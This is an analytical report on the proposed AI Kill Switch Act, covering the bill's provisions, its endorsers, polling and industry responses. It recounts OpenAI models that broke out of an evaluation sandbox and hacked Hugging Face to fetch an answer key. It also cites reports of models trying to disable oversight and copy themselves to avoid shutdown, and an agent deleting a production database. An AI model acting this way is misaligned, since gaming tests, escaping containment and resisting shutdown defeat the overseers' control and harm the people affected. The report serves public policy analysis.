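# Reactions to the AI Kill Switch Act from industry, advocates and the press

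## What the bill says and what led to it

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to keep a working means of shutting their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It targets frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which are usually expensive to train. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision.

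According to the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), no current rule requires developers to be able to intervene when an AI system starts behaving dangerously. AI safety advocacy groups immediately welcomed the bill. The debate is about how much power it would give DHS, whether a mandatory shutdown control would itself be a security vulnerability, which incidents an order could cover, and who would bear the cost if a widely used model went offline.

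### The two incidents

The announcement cites two events, both from the six weeks before the bill's introduction.

One event that led to the bill was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI datasets and other material for developers. In mid-July Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that the agent was its own. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable, unreleased model, and that the two together caused the breach. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI's description of an internal evaluation that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", though OpenAI had not asked the models to hack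 a real company.

*AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), an opinion article of 14 August, gives the plainest account of how the models got out. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a sealed environment that is supposed to have no internet access. The quickest way to pass was to find the answer key, so the model broke out of the sandbox, reached the internet, took tens of thousands of actions and got into Hugging Face's servers to fetch the answers. Lieu is a politician and wrote the article to win support for a bill, but the account agrees with OpenAI's on the essentials. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised stronger protections around future training and evaluations.

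The other case began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from Anthropic, another leading AI company. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic said, according to Roll Call, that the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Without those safeguards, the model, which was meant for general use, would identify security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them. The directive applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic redeployed the models.

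Commerce used an export law to restrict some users, and Anthropic's inability to identify them led to the full shutdown. The sponsors leave out this step in their announcement, where they say Commerce used the law "to shut down those systems". Their complaint still mostly holds. Officials were worried about a model's hacking ability but relied on a law about exports, and its effect depended on whether one company could tell its foreign customers from its American ones. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" instead.

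### A draft older than the disclosure

Most reporters tied the bill to the Hugging Face hack. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the first report on the text, said the bill came "days after" OpenAI's disclosure. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (2026) gave the same sequence. The BBC went further, saying Lieu and Moran acted "in light of" OpenAI's admission, in a story that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reposted as *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Four months later, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) still put its account of the hack under the heading "The breach behind the bill".

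The dates do not fit that story very well. A draft of the bill on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is stamped July 13, 2026, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. If PYMNTS is right that Hugging Face published its own report a week before OpenAI's, the draft predates that report too, by about a day. Unless somebody had told the sponsors privately, they had a complete text before they could have known that OpenAI's models were responsible.

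The hack may well have determined when the sponsors introduced the bill, and it clearly supplied the headlines. The June export directive is more likely to have prompted the text itself, since it came a month before the date stamp. That is still a guess based on timing, because the stamp dates only this version and drafting may have begun earlier. The early date makes the bill's exemption for incidents during testing less puzzling, since that would be a strange response to a test that went wrong.

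There is no sign that the text changed between 13 July and its introduction ten days later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the official record of the introduced version, has exactly the same long title as the draft. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a page from a service that tracks what legislation would mean for household finances, summarises the bill in Congress, and its figures match the draft's: the two coverage thresholds, the counts of deaths and damage, the reporting deadline, the appeal deadlines and both levels of fine. PRIA's page is not wholly reliable, since a note near the top describes the bill as having no numeric thresholds and the page then lists them. But Broadband Breakfast, which links to the introduced version, gives the same thresholds and fines and quotes the testing exemption in the draft's exact words. Small changes of wording might not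 show up in either summary, but a change to any of the main numbers would.

### Which systems and companies the bill covers

The bill would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002, the law that created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The bill would give powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the DHS agency that works on the security of computer networks and critical infrastructure.

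Coverage depends on a test for the system and a test for the company. Under the House draft, an AI system is a "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US price for cloud computing, as the Secretary determines it. The company's own spending does not matter, even if it trains models on its own chips. When cloud prices fall, $100 million buys more computing, so developing a system must take more computing power for the system to be covered.

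A "covered entity" must meet three conditions. It runs a covered technology or a system that incorporates one. It offers that technology to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. And it took in at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology, counting its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Because only revenue from the technology counts, a very large company with a small AI business could fall outside the definition. Because the definition includes systems that incorporate a covered technology, it seems to cover not only the laboratories that train models but also software companies that build products on someone else's model and earn enough from them. The sponsors' announcement, however, describes the duty as one on developers. Anyone who runs or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

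Both thresholds are starting values. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that, DHS would have to update the two definitions by rule. The draft tells the Secretary what to weigh:

- the burden of compliance on small businesses
- the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security, including cyberattack and defence and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities
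- what the systems can do, how companies deploy them, and how they make the model weights available (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds a copy can run it)
- anything else the Secretary finds relevant

That last item is open to broad interpretation. The draft lets DHS revise the definitions of the company and the technology, but Congress would define an incident in the law itself. Roll Call reported that CISA would also decide which security incidents count, but the draft does not give it that power.

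### The shutdown capability and the incident report

The bill would give DHS 90 days to write a rule, which it would then renew annually, requiring each covered entity to maintain four technical capabilities whether or not anything has gone wrong. The company must be able to stop inference, which means preventing the trained model from producing answers or actions. It must also be able to cut off all user access and to shut the system down. Finally, it must be able to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk of a covered incident, a violation of law or a breach of the terms of service. The draft allows either the company or the Secretary to identify that risk.

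The sponsors say in their announcement that the bill would "authorize and establish a graduated response framework", running from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, and they list the ability to throttle a system first among the things companies must maintain. The draft, however, leaves throttling off the compulsory list and puts it among the measures that the Secretary "shall consider" requiring when there is evidence of a credible risk of an incident. These include slowing inference, limiting users' access or the system's computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the system, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Secretary could apparently comply by considering all this and then writing a rule that requires only the four compulsory abilities.

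CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a covered technology, but the binding rule is due in 90 days. Companies could therefore be required to have a shutdown mechanism about three months before the government publishes its advice on what a good one looks like.

The same rule would require a covered entity to report a covered incident involving its technology to DHS within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state, local and tribal records laws.

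### What counts as a covered incident

Everything else in the bill hangs on this definition, since a covered incident triggers both the report and the government's power to give orders. The draft lists four kinds, and each counts only if it happens outside red-teaming (testing a system in a controlled setting by attacking it or provoking it to misbehave) or other structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down
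- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the technology of a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario"

The draft defines the fourth as a case in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. For example, a system might act against instructions in a setting that involves critical infrastructure or is otherwise "high-stakes", a term the draft leaves undefined. It might also change its operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation, subvert the mechanism that monitors it or shuts it down, or gain unauthorised access to its own weights. The draft introduces these examples with "including", so they do not limit the definition, which is broad if read literally. It could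 cover a customer-service agent that began issuing refunds nobody had authorised.

Only the second kind of incident requires anyone to have come to harm. A model that hid one of its abilities from a monitoring tool would meet the third definition even if it did no damage. This is easy to miss in the public descriptions of the bill. The sponsors' announcement describes DHS acting against a system "that can cause catastrophic harm", though the phrase "catastrophic harm" does not appear in the draft. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that DHS could step in when a deployed model causes such harm.

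The first kind is also broad because the draft doesn't specify who or what must sabotage a shutdown instruction. An employee or outsider who blocked the instruction would seem to create a covered incident, just as a model that failed to follow it would. For concealment, the draft requires that the technology itself do the concealing.

### The emergency order

If the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to act. Before making that determination, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under the draft, neither official can veto an order. The action ordered must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and it may be any of the four that companies must be able to carry out, up to complete shutdown.

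The government can order a shutdown only after an incident "has occurred". The draft's language about a credible risk of an incident is in the part on what companies should be technically able to do, and it doesn't let the government order a shutdown based on a risk alone. For mass casualties, the government would have to wait until people have died, but the requirement is much less restrictive for concealment or loss of control, where the incident may itself be an early warning.

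The emergency power also seems to start sooner than the rest of the bill. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability binds no one until DHS issues a rule, but the section on orders mentions no rule, and the bill itself contains working definitions of the companies, systems and incidents. The Secretary could probably issue an order on the day the bill took effect, perhaps to a company that had not yet built the controls to carry it out in an orderly way.

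A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Because the company keeps the weights and telemetry, the shutdown can be reversed and investigators can study what happened. DHS must then independently verify compliance through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. It must also report to Congress on the determination behind the order, each action it ordered and the company concerned, though the draft sets no deadline. The company can ask DHS to reconsider and can challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but a request for reconsideration does not suspend the order.

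### Penalties

DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations, such as failing to maintain the shutdown capability, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The Washington Examiner reported the $20 million as a penalty per violation, which greatly understates it. A company that barely met the revenue test, earning $500 million a year from the technology, could owe that much after 25 days of defiance. At the lower rate, a year without a working shutdown capability could cost $730 million. It is less clear whether fines of this size would deter the largest companies.

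DHS would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing a fine. In setting the amount, it would consider the seriousness of the violation, the company's culpability and record, its good-faith efforts to comply, and whether it had voluntarily disclosed the violation. The draft excuses trivial violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. DHS could subpoena documents and testimony and, where applicable law allowed, investigate both in the United States and abroad. It could also refer a case to the Attorney General, who could sue in federal district court for other relief, including over an imminent violation.

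### Where the bill stands

In late November 2026, four months after the bill's introduction, Broadband Breakfast reported that it was in the House Homeland Security Committee. By early December it appears to have had no hearing or markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it on. Support grew slowly, and Moran was the only cosponsor for nearly eight weeks. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida became the second Republican cosponsor in mid-September, and six Democrats joined on 1 October. By late October PRIA listed twelve cosponsors, ten of them Democrats.

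The Act appears to have no companion bill in the Senate. The nearest thing is a separate measure, the AI Emergency Button Act of John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, whose similar nickname makes headlines about the two bills easy to confuse. Kennedy's bill would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. But it would let the companies decide when to use the switch, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), so it has no counterpart to the DHS order. On 16 September Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He offered a bipartisan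 committee to study superintelligent AI instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

In *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, Touchberry (2026) counted this as the latest of several failures by Congress to advance AI legislation. A day earlier, in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) had described three AI proposals in the Senate, none with a timetable for a vote. Stanciuc also cited Associated Press reporting that members of both parties expected no progress. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the AP that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

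Lieu has been more hopeful. In August he told CNBC that the bill had to pass this year because AI models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). On 9 November he told Bloomberg Government that "it can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between the November election and the arrival of the new Congress in January. Nine days later House Democrats elected him caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. Broadband Breakfast notes that he will help set the agenda of a Democratic majority from January. If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it.

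## The groups that endorsed the bill and their reasons

Five advocacy groups endorsed the bill when Lieu and Moran introduced it: the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute. Their support is not very surprising, since groups like these already want tighter control of advanced AI, but they disagree about what the bill is for.

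The announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu includes a statement from each group. Its closing list of supporters mistakenly has "AI and National Security Lead", the job title of the Future of Life Institute's spokesman, in place of the institute's name.

### Who the endorsers are

The AI Policy Network is a nonprofit that lobbies Congress. Its president, Mark Beall, was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's profile *Mark Beall*. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*, which draws on lobbying disclosures, puts the group's reported lobbying at $130,000 across four filings. The group has lobbied on subjects including the risks of "uncontrolled superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and that nobody can control.

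Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that works on policy for AI and other new technologies. Brendan Steinhauser is chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI. ControlAI, whose US executive director is Connor Leahy, campaigns against the race to build AI smarter than people. Its older post *An AI 'Kill Switch'* accuses the largest technology companies of "driving recklessly" towards such AI.

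The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is the best known of the five. It has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe and calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype and an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, co-founded it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). Hamza Chaudhry, who leads FLI's work on AI and national security, gave the statement on the bill.

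These groups' funders are harder to identify. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor ARI's press release names any. Tallinn helped found FLI, but that alone does not show that he currently donates to it.

### Brakes, guarantees and legal authority

Beall's argument is commercial. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", he said, and developers who can monitor their AI agents and shut them down will release products sooner, enter riskier markets and win customers from rivals who cannot. Lieu used the same image three weeks later. The argument is a shrewd one to make to a Congress that worries about falling behind China, but Beall gave no evidence for it. If a reliable off switch wins customers, companies also have every reason to build one without a law. A law could still help if customers cannot check whether a company's switch works, since a legal duty backed by fines would give them some reason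 to trust it.

The brake comparison also fits only half of the bill. In a car, the driver works the brake, but the bill would give DHS one as well, which might not reassure a bank considering running its payments on an AI model. Although Beall talks about monitoring, the four capabilities the draft requires are all ways of stopping a system or a user, and none would help a company notice that something had gone wrong.

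Steinhauser put more weight on the missing guarantee. He said no law ensures that the companies behind the most powerful models "can actually shut a system down" when it malfunctions, does serious harm or slips out of human control. This is a claim about the law. The companies can already shut down models on their own servers. Anthropic suspended two models for every customer in June. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had permanently deactivated the model that went rogue, according to a reporter's notes in *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI.

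So the duty would mostly matter later, if a company let the ability lapse or if its models became harder to stop. Chaudhry gave a reason to worry about this when he said that, in controlled tests, advanced models had tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid shutdown. If he is right about where this is heading, a company's ability to shut down its models today is weak evidence that it will be able to do so later, and a legal duty may not be enough to ensure that it can.

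The other main argument is that the government should have its powers settled before it needs them. Steinhauser praised the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question", and Chaudhry asked for both the technical means and the legal authority to deactivate dangerous systems. Leahy said the government must be able to shut AI systems down when they threaten national security. This is the strongest part of the case, because officials had just used a law that Congress wrote for something else to issue the June export directive. Someone could think that was a poor way to handle an emergency even if they doubted that AI will ever resist shutdown or that safety controls help sell AI.

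Several endorsers, though, described a broader power than the draft contains. Under the draft, DHS can issue an order only after a covered incident has occurred. In the sponsors' announcement, however, Carson said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Chaudhry spoke of systems that "pose serious risks" and Leahy of systems that "threaten". ARI seems to have been inconsistent about this. *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, which MacKenzie published on ARI's site, gives a version of Carson's statement that omits the words about credible risk and has only "poses serious risks". In the next paragraph, MacKenzie correctly says that a shutdown order would come after a serious incident.

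The difference is smaller for concealment and loss of control, which can count as incidents before anyone is harmed. But the bill would not let the government step in just because a model looks dangerous, before it has done anything, so an endorser who wants that would need a different bill.

### Whether the bill is enough

Leahy called the bill "a great step in the right direction" and said that more work was needed on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. No other endorser mentioned extinction in the announcement. ControlAI sees an off switch for today's products as a start on a much larger problem, because companies are trying to build AI that may tamper with its own off switch.

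The Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeps to national security and American leadership in its statement on the bill, but its wider position is close to Leahy's. In *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (April 2026), its president, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed Donald Trump's remark in a television interview that AI should have such a safeguard. Aguirre went much further than the bill does, saying that people should not build highly superhuman AI at all, and that anyone who did would need controls in the chips themselves because software safety measures would not be enough. He said FLI has built prototypes of such controls. The bill asks companies to be able to stop a system but does not prescribe hardware, so a company could presumably comply with software controls, which Aguirre considers inadequate for highly superhuman AI.

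FLI was asking for an off switch three months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. The draft bill came three days before Hugging Face's first public report, which Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) dates to 16 July.

Beall wants the bill to let American AI "accelerate", which is close to the opposite of what FLI wants. His group's lobbying on superintelligence suggests that he may share more of FLI's worries than his statement shows, and that he chose the argument for its audience. Still, the coalition's members agree on little beyond the bill and its duty to keep an off switch. If the bill passed, Beall's stated reason would support faster deployment next, while FLI's would support a halt.

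The same tension appears on Lieu's own website. On 6 August his office reposted an opinion article, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), which backs the bill and says that AI companies "need to slow down their race". It cites a statement in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies asked the federal government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. On the same day Lieu told CNBC, in an interview his office also reposted, "We don't slow down how they build their models." This is an accurate description of his bill, which would require a company to be able to stop a model but would not limit how fast it builds the next one.

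Both sponsors treat the bill as only part of the answer. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu is drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure. Moran has introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act, which, according to the reposted opinion article, would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The Kill Switch Act would give them 15 days to report a covered incident to DHS, so a company might have to report the same event to two departments by different deadlines.

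### Lieu's argument and the recall comparison

Lieu made his fullest case in his opinion article of 14 August, which drew three lessons from the Hugging Face hack. The first was that advanced models will stop at nothing to finish a task. The second was that OpenAI's sandbox failed to contain the model, and good barriers will get harder to build as models improve. The third was that the model acted without malice, which leaves open what a model would do for someone malicious. "It was just trying to finish its homework", Lieu wrote, and he thought this should make readers more afraid.

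Lieu says that if he sends his son out with $4 for milk and the price has gone up to $5, his son will come home without milk rather than rob a bank for the other dollar. An AI agent, in Lieu's view, lacks the common sense that rules out the robbery. His real-world example is an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April and, when asked why, replied that it had violated every principle it had been given. The example illustrates the danger of agents better than it supports the bill, because the company needed an agent with fewer permissions or a better backup. A federal power to shut the model down for everyone would have been a strange remedy.

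Lieu describes the bill as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do." The draft requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, which should often have the same result, but it does not require DHS to try a restriction before a shutdown.

His comparison with product recalls is a stronger argument. He points out that the Food and Drug Administration orders contaminated food off the shelves, the Consumer Product Safety Commission pulls hazardous toys, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration orders recalls of cars with serious safety defects. If the government can do this to a toy, it is hard to see why the most powerful technology people have ever made should be exempt. The comparison answers the objection that an agency should never order a legal product off the market. It also fits the bill's timing, because a DHS order, like a recall, would apply to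 a product already in use, and the company would not need permission to launch it.

The trigger is different, however. In Lieu's examples, the agencies act on contamination, a hazard or a defect. A car with bad brakes is defective before it has hit anyone, but the bill has no general category for a defective model. If a model's safeguards were so weak that it might help someone build a weapon, DHS would have to wait until an event met one of the four definitions of a covered incident. In this respect the bill is weaker than the recall powers Lieu invokes. The definitions of concealment and loss of control narrow the gap, but they still require the model to have done something.

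A recall also tends to be slow and partial. Owners keep driving a recalled car until they take it to a garage, where it is usually repaired. But a company that stops a hosted model stops it for every customer at once. The closest equivalent to a repair would be moving customers to an earlier version of the model. The draft directs DHS to consider requiring companies to be able to do this, but this does not appear to be among the actions an emergency order can require.

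Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to recall than toys, which a company can at least ask customers to return. Lieu told CNBC that once a company releases weights onto the internet, people take them and change whatever they want. He said the bill as written does not cover such models. He called this "a difficult problem" and left open the possibility of including them in some kind of alert system later.

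CNBC reported that Lieu also compared the bill to crash testing. The comparison doesn't fit well, because carmakers crash cars to find faults before selling them, and the bill requires no test before release. It would suit the testing bill he is now drafting.

### The poll behind the 86%

In its announcement, Lieu's office says that 86% of voters support "requiring this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". Lieu cites the same figure in his opinion article as support for requiring AI companies to maintain that capability, and calls this about as close to consensus as a divided Washington gets.

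The number comes from a survey by the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling organisation. The institute questioned 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026, six weeks before the bill was made public and just before the Commerce Department's directive. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of every question. Respondents read the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", and 86% agreed, 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure. Agreement was 88% among Democrats, 86% among independents and 83% among Republicans.

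The survey sentence does not mention a legal requirement, companies, DHS, or who would hold the switch. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's full report on the survey, notes that the question "did not specify a mechanism". "This exact kind" is therefore wrong, because a respondent could agree with the sentence while wanting the companies alone to control the switch, or while distrusting DHS completely.

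The format probably raised the number as well. People tend to agree with statements in polls, especially when no drawback is mentioned, and it is hard to think of an argument against an off switch in the abstract. If respondents saw the questions in their published order, they had also just considered two other statements. The first was that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. The second was that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. More than 80% of respondents agreed with each.

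Support was lower when the same survey presented arguments on both sides. After reading that critics feared too much government influence over private companies, 59% of respondents favoured government testing of models for national security risks and 23% opposed it. Support ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions about federal oversight, and the institute concedes in its web summary of *The AI Safety Majority* that the size of the majority "depends on the question".

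The survey includes a result that supports Lieu better than the one he uses, because the question at least describes a legal duty on companies. Asked to choose between no regulation and mandatory safety measures for advanced models, including guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, 78% chose the mandatory measures and 8% chose no regulation. Another result is less helpful to him. On that question, 68% preferred a formal safety review before release, while 20% preferred that the government rely mostly on companies' own testing and step in mainly after problems occur. The bill's emergency power lets the government step in after problems occur. Voters who gave these answers may well like the Kill Switch Act, but they seem to want something stricter.

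The pollster, the AI Policy Institute, also has a close tie to an endorser, Beall's AI Policy Network. Daniel Colson founded both organisations and is executive director of both. The Institute's *New Polling*, a press release about earlier surveys, calls the Network its "sister advocacy organization" and quotes Beall on what "our polling" shows. The sponsors' announcement cites the survey as independent evidence of public support and then quotes Beall as the first supporter, but it does not mention that Colson runs both organisations.

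The institute published its questions and the full breakdown of answers, and it says that YouGov, an established pollster, got similar results when it repeated some of the questions in 2023. But the respondents came from opt-in web panels, so the stated margin of error of 4.2 points understates the real uncertainty. That margin covers only chance variation, not the ways in which people who join survey panels differ from people who don't.

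Other polls have also found support for regulating AI. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adult citizens and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The University of Maryland found that 78% favoured letting the government audit AI programs already in use and require companies to fix any problems. This proposal is closer to the bill than the off-switch question is, since it describes a government power over a product on the market. Republicans favoured it slightly more than Democrats did, by 82% to 78%.

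Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* discussed a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran shortly before the institute's poll. In the survey, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A member of Congress could reasonably conclude that it is politically safe either to vote for an off switch or to ignore the subject.

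### Individual researchers and commentators

Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers on AI risk, have backed related measures, but neither appears to have commented publicly on H.R. 9917. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has worked on the control of AI for years, proposed a kill switch as one of several rules for AI in *AI Regulation*, his testimony to a Senate hearing (Russell, 2023). Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed FLI's October 2025 call to suspend the development of AI that outperforms people at many tasks, SiliconANGLE reported. Russell could want a kill switch but dislike this version of one, and Bengio's signature does not commit him to a bill that FLI endorsed nine months later.

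Mowshowitz, who is more a commentator than a researcher, described the shutdown requirement as an obviously good thing after what he called a quick read. He said he was "all in favor" of the bill as a narrow measure, but he had three reservations.

He thought the fines were too small. A company might willingly pay $20 million a day if the alternative was to stop serving its main model, so he expected compliance to come mainly from court orders or the threat of other government powers, such as export controls. He also objected to the revenue test, which uses revenue from the previous calendar year. As he reads it, any new product starts out uncovered, however dangerous it is, and "Day one is the most dangerous day." He expected Congress to fix this by counting anticipated revenue or the revenue of the whole company. The flaw is at odds with Carson's principle that companies should never deploy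 an advanced model without a reliable off switch, since the bill might not cover a new model for its first months.

The third reservation concerned open-weight models, which cannot have a kill switch and which the bill leaves out. Mowshowitz expected supporters of these models to fear that a later government would effectively ban them by changing the definitions. The fear has some basis in the draft, which directs DHS to revise the definitions every year and to consider how companies make their weights available. He answered that a government that wanted such a ban already has other ways to impose one. He was also pleased that the bill has no preemption clause, which would have overridden state laws on the same subject.

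## What AI companies and trade associations said, and which laws they backed instead

Lieu and Moran listed no AI company among the bill's supporters when they introduced it. The BBC asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment that day and neither replied immediately, according to the story Lieu's office reposted. That is weak evidence of their views, because they had little time to study the bill and OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face hack only two days earlier. But as of early December 2026, neither company appears to have taken a public position.

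The positions of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, are less clear. The BBC story includes no comment from any of them on the bill and does not say that the BBC asked for one. They may well have given members of Congress their views privately, so their absence from the story is not evidence of support or opposition.

The closest thing to a company endorsement came in June, a month before the bill, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told BBC Newsnight that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal", and that he wanted the option of braking. Beall and Lieu later talked about brakes too, but Clark was asking for policy on controlling the development of AI, which the Kill Switch Act would not cover.

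TechNet, a network of technology chief executives, issued a statement in July on the FRONTIER Act, another House bill on advanced AI. The statement did not mention the Kill Switch Act. In early December, it was unclear whether six other large trade associations had a position on the Kill Switch Act: NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Information Technology Industry Council, BSA, the US Chamber of Commerce and Chamber of Progress.

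Companies must report every quarter what they lobbied Congress about, usually with bill numbers, so the reports for July to September could show who lobbied on H.R. 9917. It is unclear whether any of these companies or associations listed it. A listing would not show their position, because lobbyists do not have to state on the form whether they supported or opposed a bill.

### The louder fight over SB 1047

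In 2024 the industry commented extensively on a similar shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Before training a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down fully. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. That cost threshold is very close to the one in the Kill Switch Act. SB 1047 would also have required written safety plans and outside audits, and let the state's attorney general sue developers.

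OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules on such risks. Google, Meta, TechNet and Chamber of Progress also opposed it. But Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk backed the bill. The legislature passed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give people a false sense of security about smaller ones. The same objection could also apply to the Kill Switch Act.

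At least one of OpenAI's objections to SB 1047 does not apply to Lieu's bill, because Lieu's bill is federal. The shutdown duty was also only one part of SB 1047, so a company could have opposed that bill without objecting to the duty. But the most likely reason for the difference is that SB 1047 was close to becoming law. By August 2024 it had passed the state Senate and needed only a final round of votes and a signature. The Kill Switch Act has not had a hearing, and a company that attacked it in public, weeks after an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, would have faced some embarrassment for very little gain. This is a guess about motives, but it would explain why the companies have been quiet even if their views have not changed.

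In September 2025, after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that Wiener also wrote. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, but it does not require an off switch. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. New York then passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. A similar Illinois bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the California and New York laws. Companies that train frontier models therefore have to consider several state laws at once. The main competitors to the Kill Switch Act would override such state laws, but the Act itself would not.

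### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a broad discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Besides rules for frontier developers, it included provisions from other bipartisan bills on cybersecurity, fraud, whistleblowers, the workforce and the energy use of data centres, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains.

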